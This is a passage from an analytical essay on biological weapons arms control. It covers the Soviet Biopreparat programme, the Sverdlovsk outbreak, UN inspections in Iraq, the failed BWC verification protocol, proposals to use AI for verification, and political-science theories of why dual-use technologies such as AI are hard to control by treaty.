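| Ministry of Agriculture | Diseases of crops and livestock, under the code name Ekology |
| Ministry of Health | Research institutes, much of their work on defence against germ weapons |

Institutes of the Academy of Sciences supplied basic research. Biopreparat's main research centres were at Obolensk, south of Moscow, which specialised in bacteria, and at Koltsovo in Siberia, which specialised in viruses. Pasechnik's institute in Leningrad and an immunology institute near Moscow did related work.

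Each institute had a cover story, which Soviet officials called a legend. Former employees describe several layers. Outsiders and junior staff were told that the institute was developing vaccines, pesticides or other civilian products. People who noticed the guards and the dangerous microbes might be told in secret that the work was for defence against American germ weapons. Only those with a special clearance, known as F, were supposed to know about the offensive programme.

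The claim that the work was defensive was especially useful because it explained high-containment laboratories, military visitors and secrecy without admitting a violation. Much of the defensive work was real. The army's institute at Kirov had been developing both offensive weapons and vaccines since before the BWC. Its scientists produced an anthrax vaccine for livestock, and Soviet farm animal deaths from anthrax fell from 30,500 in 1947 to 3,500 in 1960. That vaccine work was military but would have been lawful under the BWC, unlike Biopreparat's weapons work.

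A ban on weaponized AI that applied only to defence ministries would not cover an organisation like Biopreparat, but one that treated all military research as suspect would include defensive work comparable to the anthrax vaccine.

The cover worked partly because Soviet industry already grew microbes in enormous quantities to make drugs, dietary supplements and protein for animal feed. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight standby plants that could make germs for weapons if war seemed likely. Together they could have begun producing thousands of tonnes of agents within a year of an order. The largest known plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could make an estimated 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months.

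The BWC forbids producing and stockpiling agents for hostile purposes, but it does not expressly mention standby plants, such as a factory that makes pesticide in peacetime and could make anthrax later. The CWC fills this gap for chemical weapons by requiring members to declare their chemical weapons factories and destroy them or, with permission, convert them. The Soviet programme also broke the BWC more plainly, because it developed new strains for weapons and the army kept stocks.

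### How many people and places

Published figures for the size of the programme differ widely, mostly because they count different things.

| Estimate | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 50 sites | Research, development and production sites in all four parts of the programme, without the Aral Sea test site | Leitenberg, from interviews and documents |
| About 40 sites in 15 cities | All of Biopreparat in 1988, including ordinary medicine factories | Later histories of Biopreparat |
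| 5 research institutes, 3 pilot plants and 5 production plants | The part of Biopreparat most closely tied to weapons | Later histories of Biopreparat |
| 30,000 to 40,000 people | Biopreparat's whole workforce | Later histories; Alibek also gave a figure above 30,000 |
| About 60,000 people | The whole Soviet programme | Alibek |

The figure of 30,000 staff includes workers who bottled antibiotics at Biopreparat factories and may never have heard of the weapons. Nobody has published a reliable count of the people who knowingly worked on them, and because of the secrecy even Alibek could only have estimated the number. The number of sites is more certain, since Western officials and scientists later visited many of them.

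The programme also achieved less than its size suggests. Leitenberg writes that by 1990 the Soviet Union had tested and approved 13 agents and the means to deliver them, but that its stockpiles still held only conventional strains. Genetic engineering had justified the programme's expansion, yet after almost twenty years no engineered strains had reached the arsenal.

### Sverdlovsk, 1979

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten or handled meat from infected animals. This was plausible, since anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and people do catch it that way. The KGB took away hospital records.

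The city also had a military germ factory, in a closed area known as Compound 19. American intelligence suspected an accident there, and in March 1980, while BWC members were holding their first review conference in Geneva, the United States publicly asked Moscow for an explanation. The Soviet government repeated the story about meat. American officials could not prove otherwise because the treaty gave them no right to visit. It allowed them to complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

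Some Western scientists accepted the Soviet account of tainted meat, including Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had helped persuade Nixon's officials to abandon germ weapons. In 1988 he helped arrange for Soviet doctors to present it to American audiences. He changed his mind after he took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples from the victims, which showed that people had inhaled the bacteria. The team also worked out where victims had been during the day in early April. Most had been in a narrow strip running downwind from Compound 19, and animals had died in villages farther along the same line, a pattern that tainted meat could not explain.

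Boris Yeltsin, who was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, said in 1992 that the military had caused it. Alibek later wrote that workers had failed to replace a filter, but he was not there and was repeating what colleagues told him.

Zilinskas writes that the defence ministry closed the damaged production plant soon after the accident and moved its work to Stepnogorsk. The accident shifted production from an army compound to a nominally civilian Biopreparat site, where Alibek became director in the 1980s. The government improved its cover in response to international suspicion.

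### The defectors and Gorbachev

Western governments knew little about the programme for most of its existence. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that American intelligence on it was sparse and often of doubtful value in the 1970s, and only a little better in the 1980s. Satellites could photograph Biopreparat's buildings but not the work inside them.

That changed in October 1989, when Pasechnik contacted the British embassy during a business trip to Paris. He told British and American officials more than they had learned from years of surveillance. The network he described was much larger than they had imagined, and its projects included new strains of plague.

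In March 1990 Britain and the United States jointly asked the Soviet government to end the programme. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen further occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which President Bush, Margaret Thatcher or their senior officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev or his foreign minister. They did so in private, partly to avoid weakening a Soviet leader with whom they were ending the Cold War.

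Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, but Leitenberg says Politburo papers show "with absolute certainty" that he knew about it. The Politburo had discussed it since November 1986 under the heading "Special Problems", and officials had proposed destroying the stockpiles and keeping the rest of the programme. The destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989.

Leitenberg offers some reasons that help explain why Gorbachev didn't close the laboratories. Military officials habitually lied to him and to the Politburo, and by 1990 he was dealing with food shortages, German reunification and republics that wanted independence. He was also relying on the hard-liners who most wanted to keep the programme. These reasons don't excuse his denials to foreign leaders.

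In January 1991 Gorbachev's government let a British and American team visit four Biopreparat institutes. The team found clean, sterile production tanks and laboratories without equipment, and the hosts answered its questions with denials or evasions. In December a Soviet team that included Alibek toured former weapons sites in the United States. By his own account, he saw that the American programme had ended and realised that the main reason he had been given for his work was false. He left government service soon afterwards.

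### Yeltsin's admission and the Trilateral Statement

In early 1992, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian president Yeltsin publicly admitted under American pressure that the country had run an offensive programme in violation of the BWC, and that it was still going on. He promised to abolish it and to dismiss the officials responsible, but Leitenberg writes that he did neither properly. The officers who had run the programme stayed in their posts and advised him to continue it.

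Further defectors told Western governments that the work had not stopped, so in September 1992 the United States and Britain got Russia to agree to the Trilateral Statement, which committed it to allow visits to its biological sites, including military ones. Non-military sites came first, and some were visited in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams also visited sites in the United States and Britain, including plants of the drug company Pfizer.

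No foreign team has visited the Russian defence ministry's three main biological institutes, at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Sergiyev Posad. Negotiators argued over the terms of visits from 1993 until the three governments gave up in 1996. Russia wanted equal access to its partners' facilities, which was reasonable in principle, but Leitenberg thinks Russian officials used the talks to avoid opening anything. President Clinton and his staff repeatedly appealed to Yeltsin without result.

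The agreement depended on the weakest government involved and on officers who had much to hide. American and British leaders also wanted Yeltsin's help with many other matters, such as removing nuclear weapons from former Soviet republics, and they never pushed for access to the military institutes hard enough to put that help at risk.

### Converting the laboratories

Western aid worked much better at the civilian sites. By the early 1990s Biopreparat's scientists often went unpaid for months, and American officials feared that Iran, Iraq or terrorists would hire them. The United States and the European Union funded peaceful research for the scientists and safer storage for dangerous microbes. In return, foreign scientists could enter laboratories that had been secret a few years earlier.

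Leitenberg thinks this access gave real assurance that the former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry institutes had moved to legitimate research and commerce. On the feared spread of experts and materials to other states, he writes that "virtually no proliferation apparently took place". The Koltsovo institute now keeps one of the world's two authorised collections of smallpox virus, under World Health Organization (WHO) supervision, and sold a vaccine during the coronavirus pandemic.

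In 2000 Russian scientists told the *New York Times* that aid money had been diverted to germ warfare work. Money is hard to trace inside an institute with several sources of funds. Foreign visitors could see what scientists did in the laboratories they shared, but not what those scientists might do elsewhere.

Kazakhstan's new government did not want to keep the germ factory it had inherited at Stepnogorsk, and worked with the United States to dismantle the production lines. On the Aral Sea island, American and Uzbek teams treated pits where the Soviet army had buried anthrax. Former Soviet republics that wanted to end the programme did so fairly quickly, but Russia's defence ministry wanted to keep its institutes closed and could not be forced to open them.

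### What each side says now

After Vladimir Putin became acting president at the end of 1999, the Russian government withdrew Yeltsin's admission. It has since maintained that the Soviet Union did only defensive research. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Russian law now makes it a crime to reveal information about the old offensive programme.

In February 2012 Putin wrote in a newspaper article that future weapons would draw on new principles, including "genetic" ones. His defence minister then publicly promised to carry out the tasks the article set. Zilinskas and Leitenberg find this alarming, because it is hard to imagine a genetic weapon that would not violate the BWC. The word appeared in a list with beam and "psychophysical" weapons, so it may have been loose talk about advanced technology. The Russian government never clarified what he meant.

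After many years of expressing doubts about Russian compliance, the US State Department said in April 2021 that Russia "maintains" an offensive programme and is violating the BWC. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an article in a Georgetown University journal, notes that this was the department's first explicit finding of the kind, and that Washington did not raise it formally under the treaty. The US State Department (2025) again included Russia in its annual compliance report, along with China, North Korea and Iran. Press accounts of that edition differ. CBN's *U.S. Presses Moscow for Answers After Mysterious Death at Russian Pathogen Lab* quotes it as finding that Russia still has an "offensive biological warfare program", while The Washington Times (2025) described research that "raises concerns" about compliance.

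The public versions of these reports give conclusions but little evidence. In 2024 commercial satellite images showed large new buildings at the military virus institute in Sergiyev Posad, and some looked like high-containment laboratories. An army may lawfully run such laboratories for vaccine research, as the American army does at Fort Detrick. The stronger reason for suspicion is that the Russian institutes once worked on weapons and have never let outsiders in to check that they stopped.

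Russia denies the accusation and says it neither holds biological weapons nor illegally develops or produces them, according to the *Russia Biological Overview* by NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce the threat of mass-casualty weapons. Russian officials have also accused the United States of running military biological work in Ukraine. In November 2022 the UN Security Council rejected a Russian proposal to investigate the claim.

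Moscow revived the charge in 2026, after Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, released documents about American funding for foreign laboratories. Russia's defence ministry argued that the documents show Ukrainian laboratories studying plague, anthrax and other dangerous diseases, and so support its claim of a treaty violation, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). In *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*, a report in the Moscow newspaper Kommersant, the deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov complains that neither the US nor Ukraine has answered Russia's questions.

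Studying those germs doesn't break the BWC, and public health laboratories in a country where anthrax infects cattle need to recognise it. The American programme in Ukraine grew out of the effort to secure former Soviet laboratories, so Russia is now using part of the conversion work as evidence of a weapons programme. To support the accusation, Russia would need evidence of a hostile purpose or of a stock that the laboratories couldn't justify, and the documents as Russia describes them provide neither.

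By the same standard, the closed Russian institutes alone do not prove the American charge. But that charge is the stronger of the two, because Russia's military institutes belonged to a weapons programme that its own president admitted, whereas nobody has produced comparable evidence about the Ukrainian laboratories. *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* (2026), published by the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow research organisation, says that without a means of checking compliance, the treaty is becoming "an arena for political accusations".

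Suspicion formed quickly after Darya Shipilova, a 28-year-old technician at a plague research institute in Irkutsk, Siberia, died of pneumonia in October 2026. Russian officials said that tests had found none of the germs she worked with, but did not identify the cause. Callaway's *Death in Siberia lab sparks plague fears* reports that American experts asked why, in that case, the authorities had quarantined more than 200 people. UNN's *The Russian Federation refused to disclose data to the WHO*, a Ukrainian summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, says that Russia turned down five requests for details and that the defence ministry had helped to equip the institute.

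Nothing published connects her death to weapons. An accident in a public health laboratory would be enough to explain it, and many armies pay for research on plague. Since Sverdlovsk, though, few people abroad trust a Russian statement that an outbreak has an innocent cause, even when it may be true.

### What the treaty changed

The BWC did not stop the Soviet programme, and it may have made the programme more attractive. Zilinskas argues that Soviet planners valued weapons that no adversary knew about or could prepare for. Once the United States closed its own programme and joined the treaty, the Soviet Union could expect a large lead. The treaty had no inspections, which diplomats later tried and failed to add, so the risk of discovery was small.

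The treaty did make the weapons harder to keep and use. The Soviet government had kept its earlier germ weapons secret too, but according to Zilinskas it now classified the programme above even its nuclear work, because germ weapons were about to become illegal. Few officers could know about it. Between 1990 and 1993 American researchers interviewed former Soviet planners at length about strategy, and the words "biology" and "biological" appear nowhere in the two volumes that resulted. Such secrecy makes it hard to train an army to use the weapons, and a government can't deter anyone with weapons it denies having. Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude that the expensive programme added nothing to the country's security.

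The BWC also changed what other governments could demand. The Soviet Union could still legally hold chemical weapons in 1990, so the United States had to cut its own stocks to get the Soviet ones reduced. But the United States could insist that the Soviet germ weapons programme close completely, and offer nothing in return, because Moscow had already promised not to have such weapons. This helps to explain why Gorbachev lied about the programme instead of defending it, and why Yeltsin was admitting a violation when he acknowledged it.

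Having grounds for protest did not end the work. The United States and Britain could not protest effectively without Pasechnik's information, and nobody in Moscow would admit they were right until the Soviet Union collapsed. Even then, they gained entry only to the laboratories whose owners needed their money.

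## Can inspectors tell a weapons laboratory from a civilian one?

Britain and the United States learned what Biopreparat was from a defector, because the BWC has no inspectors. Most of its negotiators doubted that inspections of biology could work. Two episodes in the 1990s tested that belief. United Nations teams with almost unlimited powers searched Iraq for biological weapons, and diplomats drafted an inspection system for the BWC that never came into force. In Iraq, inspectors did recognise a weapons plant, though they relied more on purchase records and poor explanations than on what they saw in the building.

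### The clause that Britain wanted

Britain's 1969 draft did not provide for routine inspections. It would have let a state that believed an enemy had attacked it with biological weapons ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate. A state that only suspected another of making such weapons could have complained to the Security Council. Britain also drafted a Council resolution telling the Secretary-General to prepare for investigations so that a team could leave without delay.

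Neither the Soviet draft of March 1971 nor the final text gives the Secretary-General a role. Under Article VI, any member may complain to the Security Council, and members promise to cooperate with any investigation it starts, but each of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Something like the British clause returned in 1987, when the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate reports of chemical or biological weapons use. That power still doesn't let him send a team to a laboratory just because a government suspects weapons work there.

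Britain conceded in 1968 that verification in the usual sense was not possible for biological weapons, but argued that a ban was worth having anyway. Satellites could count missile silos, but a germ laboratory fits in an ordinary building. A laboratory making weapons can destroy its cultures before a visit and regrow them afterwards from a frozen vial. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors as spies, so a draft treaty that required them would probably have failed.

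A weapons programme can also be much smaller than the Soviet one. South Africa ratified the BWC in 1975 and in the following decade set up a secret programme, Project Coast, to develop poisons and germs for use against opponents of apartheid. At its height Project Coast was smaller than many university departments, with about 20 scientists and 145 other employees according to Daily Maverick's *Peace-driven science rises from the ashes of apartheid-era bioterrorism* (2026).

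### Declarations, consultations and complaints

Members of the BWC rely mainly on yearly declarations. In 1991 they added forms on vaccine factories and on any offensive programme since 1946. About 70 members, well under half, sent a declaration in 2011, and recently somewhat more than 100, a little over half, have done so. Some governments let only other members read theirs.

Daily Maverick reports that South Africa has filed declarations reliably since 1993 and has argued for binding verification. But no one checks whether declarations are true. The Soviet Union took part in the first exchange, in 1987, without disclosing its weapons work. Declarations are still useful because they commit a government to a specific account of its laboratories, and other governments can ask questions when a satellite photograph or scientific paper doesn't fit that account.

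Article V commits members to consult one another, and a member that suspects a violation can ask for a formal meeting of all members. Cuba was the first to do so, in 1997, when it accused the United States of releasing a crop-eating insect from an aircraft that had flown over the island the previous October. The United States said the pilot had released smoke to signal his position to another plane. After the meeting, the British chairman reported that members could not reach a definite conclusion because the subject was so technical and so much time had passed.

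Russia used the same procedure in June 2022, four months after it invaded Ukraine. At the meeting in Geneva that August and September, it presented documents that it said came from Ukrainian laboratories, and asked why the Pentagon had paid for work there and why the laboratories kept dangerous germs. It also cited an American patent for a drone that releases infected mosquitoes, and a Ukrainian company's enquiry about fitting spraying equipment to a Turkish drone. The United States and Ukraine answered that the laboratories belonged to Ukraine's public health and veterinary services, and that the money came from the programme to secure former Soviet germ collections. The American delegation added that granting a patent doesn't authorise anyone to build the device.

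Most delegations that spoke found these answers convincing, but Russia did not, and the final report recorded that there was no consensus. Russia then became the first state to complain to the Security Council under Article VI. It proposed a commission made up of the Council's 15 members, including Russia itself and the United States, which it had accused. On 2 November 2022 Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even if no permanent member had opposed it.

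The procedure made Russia put its accusations in writing, and other governments could see how little they proved. But no independent expert visited a laboratory to settle the matter. An inspectorate would have helped Ukraine as well as Russia, because the BWC has no recognised way for an innocent government to show that it is innocent.

### The search in Iraq

The Security Council gave inspectors far more power in Iraq than any treaty does. After the 1991 Gulf War, it said it would lift trade sanctions only if Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check all but the nuclear work. UNSCOM's teams could arrive at any site without notice, take samples, copy documents, question staff and fly over the country.

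Iraq first declared that it had no biological weapons or related facilities. When inspectors arrived in August 1991, it admitted to a small military research programme, which it described as defensive. It had already demolished laboratories at Salman Pak, one of the main research sites.

Inspectors visited the al-Hakam plant, in the desert south-west of Baghdad, later that year. Iraq said the plant grew microbes to make protein for animal feed, and later said it also made a bacterial pesticide for farmers. Both products need fermenters, and the plant did make some of each after the war, so the cover story was partly true. Iraq had cleaned the site before anyone came, and the plant stayed open for more than four years while inspectors tried to work out what it had been for.

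Several things about Iraq's account did not make sense.

| Iraq's explanation | What inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Al-Hakam was an ordinary commercial plant | Its buildings stood far apart behind guarded fences, with bunkers, a long way from any market |
| It dried bacteria to make a pesticide | The particles were small enough to lodge in the lungs and would have drifted off a field |
| Hospitals needed the nutrients on which laboratories grow bacteria | Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes in 1988, and its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year |
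| Rioters destroyed the missing nutrients in 1991 | About 17 tonnes were missing, and the supporting papers looked unreliable |

The nutrients, or growth media, were the most important clue. At the hospitals' rate of use, 39 tonnes would have lasted nearly 200 years, but the material keeps for only a few years. It had also come in large drums, while hospital laboratories buy small packs that they can finish before they spoil. Foreign suppliers confirmed the sales. In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that Iraq had probably used the missing media to grow germs for weapons.

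On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk at al-Hakam, but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq expected him to talk, so it led inspectors to boxes of documents at a chicken farm and admitted that it had filled 25 missile warheads and more than 150 bombs with biological agents. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of al-Hakam in 1996.

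UNSCOM inspectors first got Iraq to admit to a biological weapons programme by comparing its imports with its plausible civilian needs. Hussein Kamel's defection, which is often credited with exposing the programme, came later and forced Iraq to admit to the finished weapons. The general purpose criterion calls for the same comparison, which takes skilled people to make. UNSCOM also had years to work, and sanctions gave Iraq a reason to keep answering its questions. A treaty inspectorate would not have that leverage over a member in good standing.

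Iraq had lied for four years and could not persuade anyone that it had stopped. Inspectors left in December 1998 without confirming that its account was complete. Before the 2003 invasion, the American government claimed that Iraq was making germs for weapons in mobile laboratories, relying largely on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted lying. A new UN inspection team spent the last months before the war looking for such weapons and found none. American investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no stocks and concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed them in 1991. The UN teams had the better record in both periods, but they could not prove in either that nothing was hidden.

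### The protocol negotiations, 1995 to 2001

Iraq's programme and Yeltsin's admission about the Soviet one persuaded many governments that the BWC needed checks. A group of experts examined 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993, from satellite surveillance to resident inspectors. It concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could increase confidence in compliance. The treaty's members then set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. The group first met in January 1995, and Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat, chaired it from that July.

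In March 2001 Tóth proposed a compromise text of about 200 pages. Each member would have had to declare its biodefence programme, its highest-security laboratories, and certain vaccine plants and other sites with large fermenters or dangerous germs. A new organisation would have sent teams to randomly chosen declared sites, with about two weeks' notice, to check the declarations and encourage openness. Members could also have asked for an investigation of a suspicious outbreak or of any site, declared or not, subject to a vote by a council of members.

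Military laboratories could have gone on working under these rules. A defence ministry would have declared its vaccine research and received visitors.

On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the group that the United States could not accept the text, even with changes. He argued that the protocol would not help verify compliance, would do little to deter a state that wanted germ weapons, and would put business secrets and national security at risk.

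The most serious argument was that inspections could create false confidence. A team that arrives with two weeks' notice at a site the host has chosen to declare will almost certainly see lawful work. A cheating government could then cite the visit as proof of innocence, while other governments relaxed. British and American visitors to Biopreparat institutes in 1991 found clean tanks and got evasive answers, even though they already knew from Pasechnik what to look for.

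Supporters replied that the visits were meant to make false declarations riskier, not to catch a weapons programme by themselves. A cheating state would have had to keep up a convincing civilian business or build, supply and staff a second, undeclared site in secret. Inspectors in Iraq had exploited difficulties like these. Supporters also pointed out that American negotiators had pressed for narrower declarations and less intrusive visits, so it was odd for Washington to complain that the result was too weak.

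Drug companies had more to fear from inspections than the chemical companies that accepted them under the CWC. A biologist who takes a few cells of a company's best strain has a working copy of the product, because the cells multiply, while a chemist who learns that a plant makes a certain solvent still can't make it cheaply. The main American trade association for drug makers therefore opposed random visits, though it could accept investigations where there was a specific suspicion. The draft BWC protocol let hosts control access, much as the CWC does, and allowed sampling on random visits only if the host agreed. Britain and several other countries had tried out visits at working plants and thought companies could protect their secrets. Government safety inspectors also visit drug factories regularly, though a company may reasonably trust its own regulator more than a visitor from a rival's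 country.

Defence officials worried that visits would reveal which germs their vaccines could not stop. Managed access could reduce that risk but not remove it. Six weeks after Mahley's speech, the *New York Times* disclosed the three secret American biodefence projects, which made the objection look less innocent. Under the protocol the United States would have had to declare its biodefence programme and face questions about what it covered, and some critics suspected that this had influenced the decision to reject the protocol.

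The United States was right that the protocol could not have verified compliance, if that means finding every violation. Its case that members were better off without the protocol was much less convincing, because the real alternative was no checks at all. American officials proposed other steps, such as national criminal laws and stronger UN powers to investigate outbreaks, but none would have let outsiders into a suspected laboratory.

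Other governments could have adopted the protocol without the United States, but few wanted one that left out the largest biotechnology industry. Some also had their own objections, which they did not have to defend once the United States rejected it. Several developing countries, for instance, had wanted the protocol to weaken the Australia Group's export controls, and Western states had refused. On the last day of the BWC's review conference in December 2001, the American delegation, led by John Bolton, proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The conference adjourned for a year, and when it resumed, members settled for annual discussions of narrower subjects.

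### The Working Group

Verification returned to the formal agenda in December 2022, when the BWC's ninth review conference set up a Working Group to strengthen the treaty. The group covers seven topics, including compliance and verification, declarations, and help for poorer countries. It decides by consensus, so a single government can block the result.

The group's seventh session, in December 2025, was supposed to produce a final report but did not. The annual meeting of all members that followed lasted one day instead of three because Russia blocked its agenda. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings from Geneva since 2006, covered the next two attempts in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) and *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Delegates had agreed on about 75 per cent of the draft report by the end of the February session and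 93.5 per cent after the August session, though some of that agreement was only informal.

These percentages overstate how close the BWC is to having inspectors. On verification, the draft would create another working group, which the review conference due in 2027 would have to establish and which would then discuss possible measures. Countries already disagree about the group's remit. In February the United States wanted it to concentrate on the ban itself and the duty to destroy stocks, while others wanted it to cover every provision, including the promise to share biology for peaceful purposes. Some delegations insist that only legally binding measures can verify anything, while others would accept a binding core with voluntary additions. In August CBW Events recorded that the United States had raised questions about the words "legally-binding", and that Iran and Russia had objected to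 parts of the draft in recent sessions.

The tenth and last planned session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention*, and the annual meeting on 14–16 December will set the review conference's dates. Members have agreed each paragraph only on condition that they adopt the whole report, so the 93.5 per cent agreed so far would bind nobody if the talks failed. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to wonder whether they could do more through the Geneva Protocol, where there is no dispute about peaceful cooperation.

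Guthrie also defends the treaty as it stands. Biological weapons have not spread as widely as many commentators feared, and he gives the BWC much of the credit. The claim is plausible for open arsenals, which no government now admits to having. It is harder to judge for hidden ones, because by the same test the treaty would have seemed to be working until 1989, despite the secret Soviet programme.

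### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a sharp change for the United States, which had resisted verification talks since 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant" (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*).

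Little came of it. The Trench's commentary *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a long-standing observer of the BWC meetings, notes that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that the White House published no plan. The United States submitted no working paper to the December 2025 session, but held a lunchtime event on 15 December. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as a question for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and didn't connect it with AI. When someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone would establish that such a system worked, the speakers avoided the question.

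Fluegel thinks BWC members should treat the speech as a political opportunity and worry less about its technical content. He recommends engaging the administration through projects it might like, such as sending American AI tools to poorer countries to help them prepare declarations. That could increase the number of declarations but would not make them more accurate. When he wrote in early December 2025, he already feared the opportunity was passing, and the American questions about binding measures the following August suggest he was right.

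Researchers have proposed more limited uses of AI. SIPRI (2026) considers using it to monitor laboratory activity, classify goods for export control and prepare reports, alongside shared digital records that are hard to alter without detection. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review predicts that the American system will face the same political and technical obstacles as earlier diplomacy, but concludes that some uses are compatible with the treaty and worth testing.

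Software might help inspectors most by looking for mismatches like the one that exposed al-Hakam, between Iraq's imports of growth media and its hospitals' needs. It could search customs records, company accounts, scientific papers and satellite images from many countries at once. But it could find only what someone had recorded, and a government could falsify its own customs data. Developers would also struggle to test the software, since historians know of only a handful of weapons programmes, most of them decades old.

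Even a very good program would produce many false alarms, because weapons laboratories are rare. Suppose the world has 10,000 relevant laboratories and five of them do weapons work. A program that detects 95 per cent of weapons laboratories and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others would probably find all five, but it would also flag about 200 that do no weapons work. Only about one in 40 of the flagged laboratories would be a weapons laboratory. Inspectors would have to visit them to find out which, and the BWC has no inspectors.

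## What makes a dual-use technology hard to control, and where does AI fall?

Chemical and biological weapons plants can both pass for ordinary factories, yet the CWC has inspectors and the BWC doesn't. Some political scientists explain differences like this by what else inspectors would learn during a visit. Two of them have applied this explanation to AI and concluded that a treaty on military AI would face problems that states could not solve.

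### The cost of letting inspectors in

Two rivals that cut their forces together can keep the same balance of power and save money, yet states rarely agree to do so. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to a transparency-security trade-off, in which access good enough to reveal cheating may also reveal secrets that a rival could exploit. Inspectors who check a base for banned missiles, for example, may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman argue that this deters honest states from proving their honesty through inspections, so the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat, is incomplete.

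Coe and Vaynman turn the argument into a mathematical model of one state that might arm and another that monitors it. If one ignores the discount that people apply to future benefits, the monitored state has no reason to cheat in secret as long as

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, G is the cheat's gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. Both chances are on the left because the cheat loses the reward if the weapon appears or if monitors find the work first.

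Suppose a secret attempt has a one in ten chance of succeeding each year, the weapon is worth 60 to the cheat, trying costs 1 and the reward for keeping the deal is 10. The attempt then has an expected gain of 5, and monitors must have at least a 44 per cent chance of detecting it each year to deter it. If spies and satellites can manage only 20 per cent, the two states need inspectors. But to reach 44 per cent, inspectors might have to tour military bases, and they would then know how to defeat the bases' defences. The monitoring state might then prefer attacking to keeping the deal, so the other state would refuse the inspections.

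In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make the inspections more thorough.

Dual use makes the trade-off worse, because the more a weapon resembles a civilian product, the harder it is to identify by satellite and the closer inspectors need to get. Coe and Vaynman compare two ways of preventing nuclear weapons. To check a ban on making the explosive material, inspectors need to visit a few large plants. To check a ban on turning that material into bombs, they might have to visit many military bases, because the work is quick, needs little space and can look like tests of ordinary explosives.

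They use the trade-off to explain why Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s even when it no longer had weapons to hide. In their account, Iraq expected the United States to use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France refused to trust Germany without them. The most successful agreements of that period limited battleships, which spies could count.

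The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused, since some of these governments might have kept arming even if inspections had carried no risk.

### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two properties of a technology determine how severe the trade-off is. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military form from its civilian one. They judge it by the technology's physical appearance, how people develop and produce it, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert the civilian version to military use. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, whereas many military drones look the same as commercial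 ones.

Integration is how widely a technology is used across armed forces and the economy. Vaynman and Volpe rate military and civilian integration separately, based on the technology's range of uses and its cost, since cheap technologies spread further. Inspectors learn more from a visit when integration is high. An inspector looking for banned armed drones in a commercial drone factory also sees how many drones of every kind the country could build in a war. The owner may lose trade secrets too, though Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments worry about military secrets first.

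Low distinguishability means inspectors need to see more, and high integration means they could do more harm with what they see. Each property can be high or low, which gives four combinations.

| Technology | Main obstacle to a treaty | Predicted result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | Few obstacles | Best prospects | Long-range missiles since 1970 |
| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | Detecting violations | Some treaties, with a narrow scope or intrusive inspections | Nuclear technology |
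| Easy to distinguish, wide use | Protecting other secrets | Some treaties, checked by spies and satellites or by restricted visits | Warships |
| Hard to distinguish, wide use | Both | Almost no treaties | Drones since 2006 |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone".

### Testing the theory on weapons since 1760

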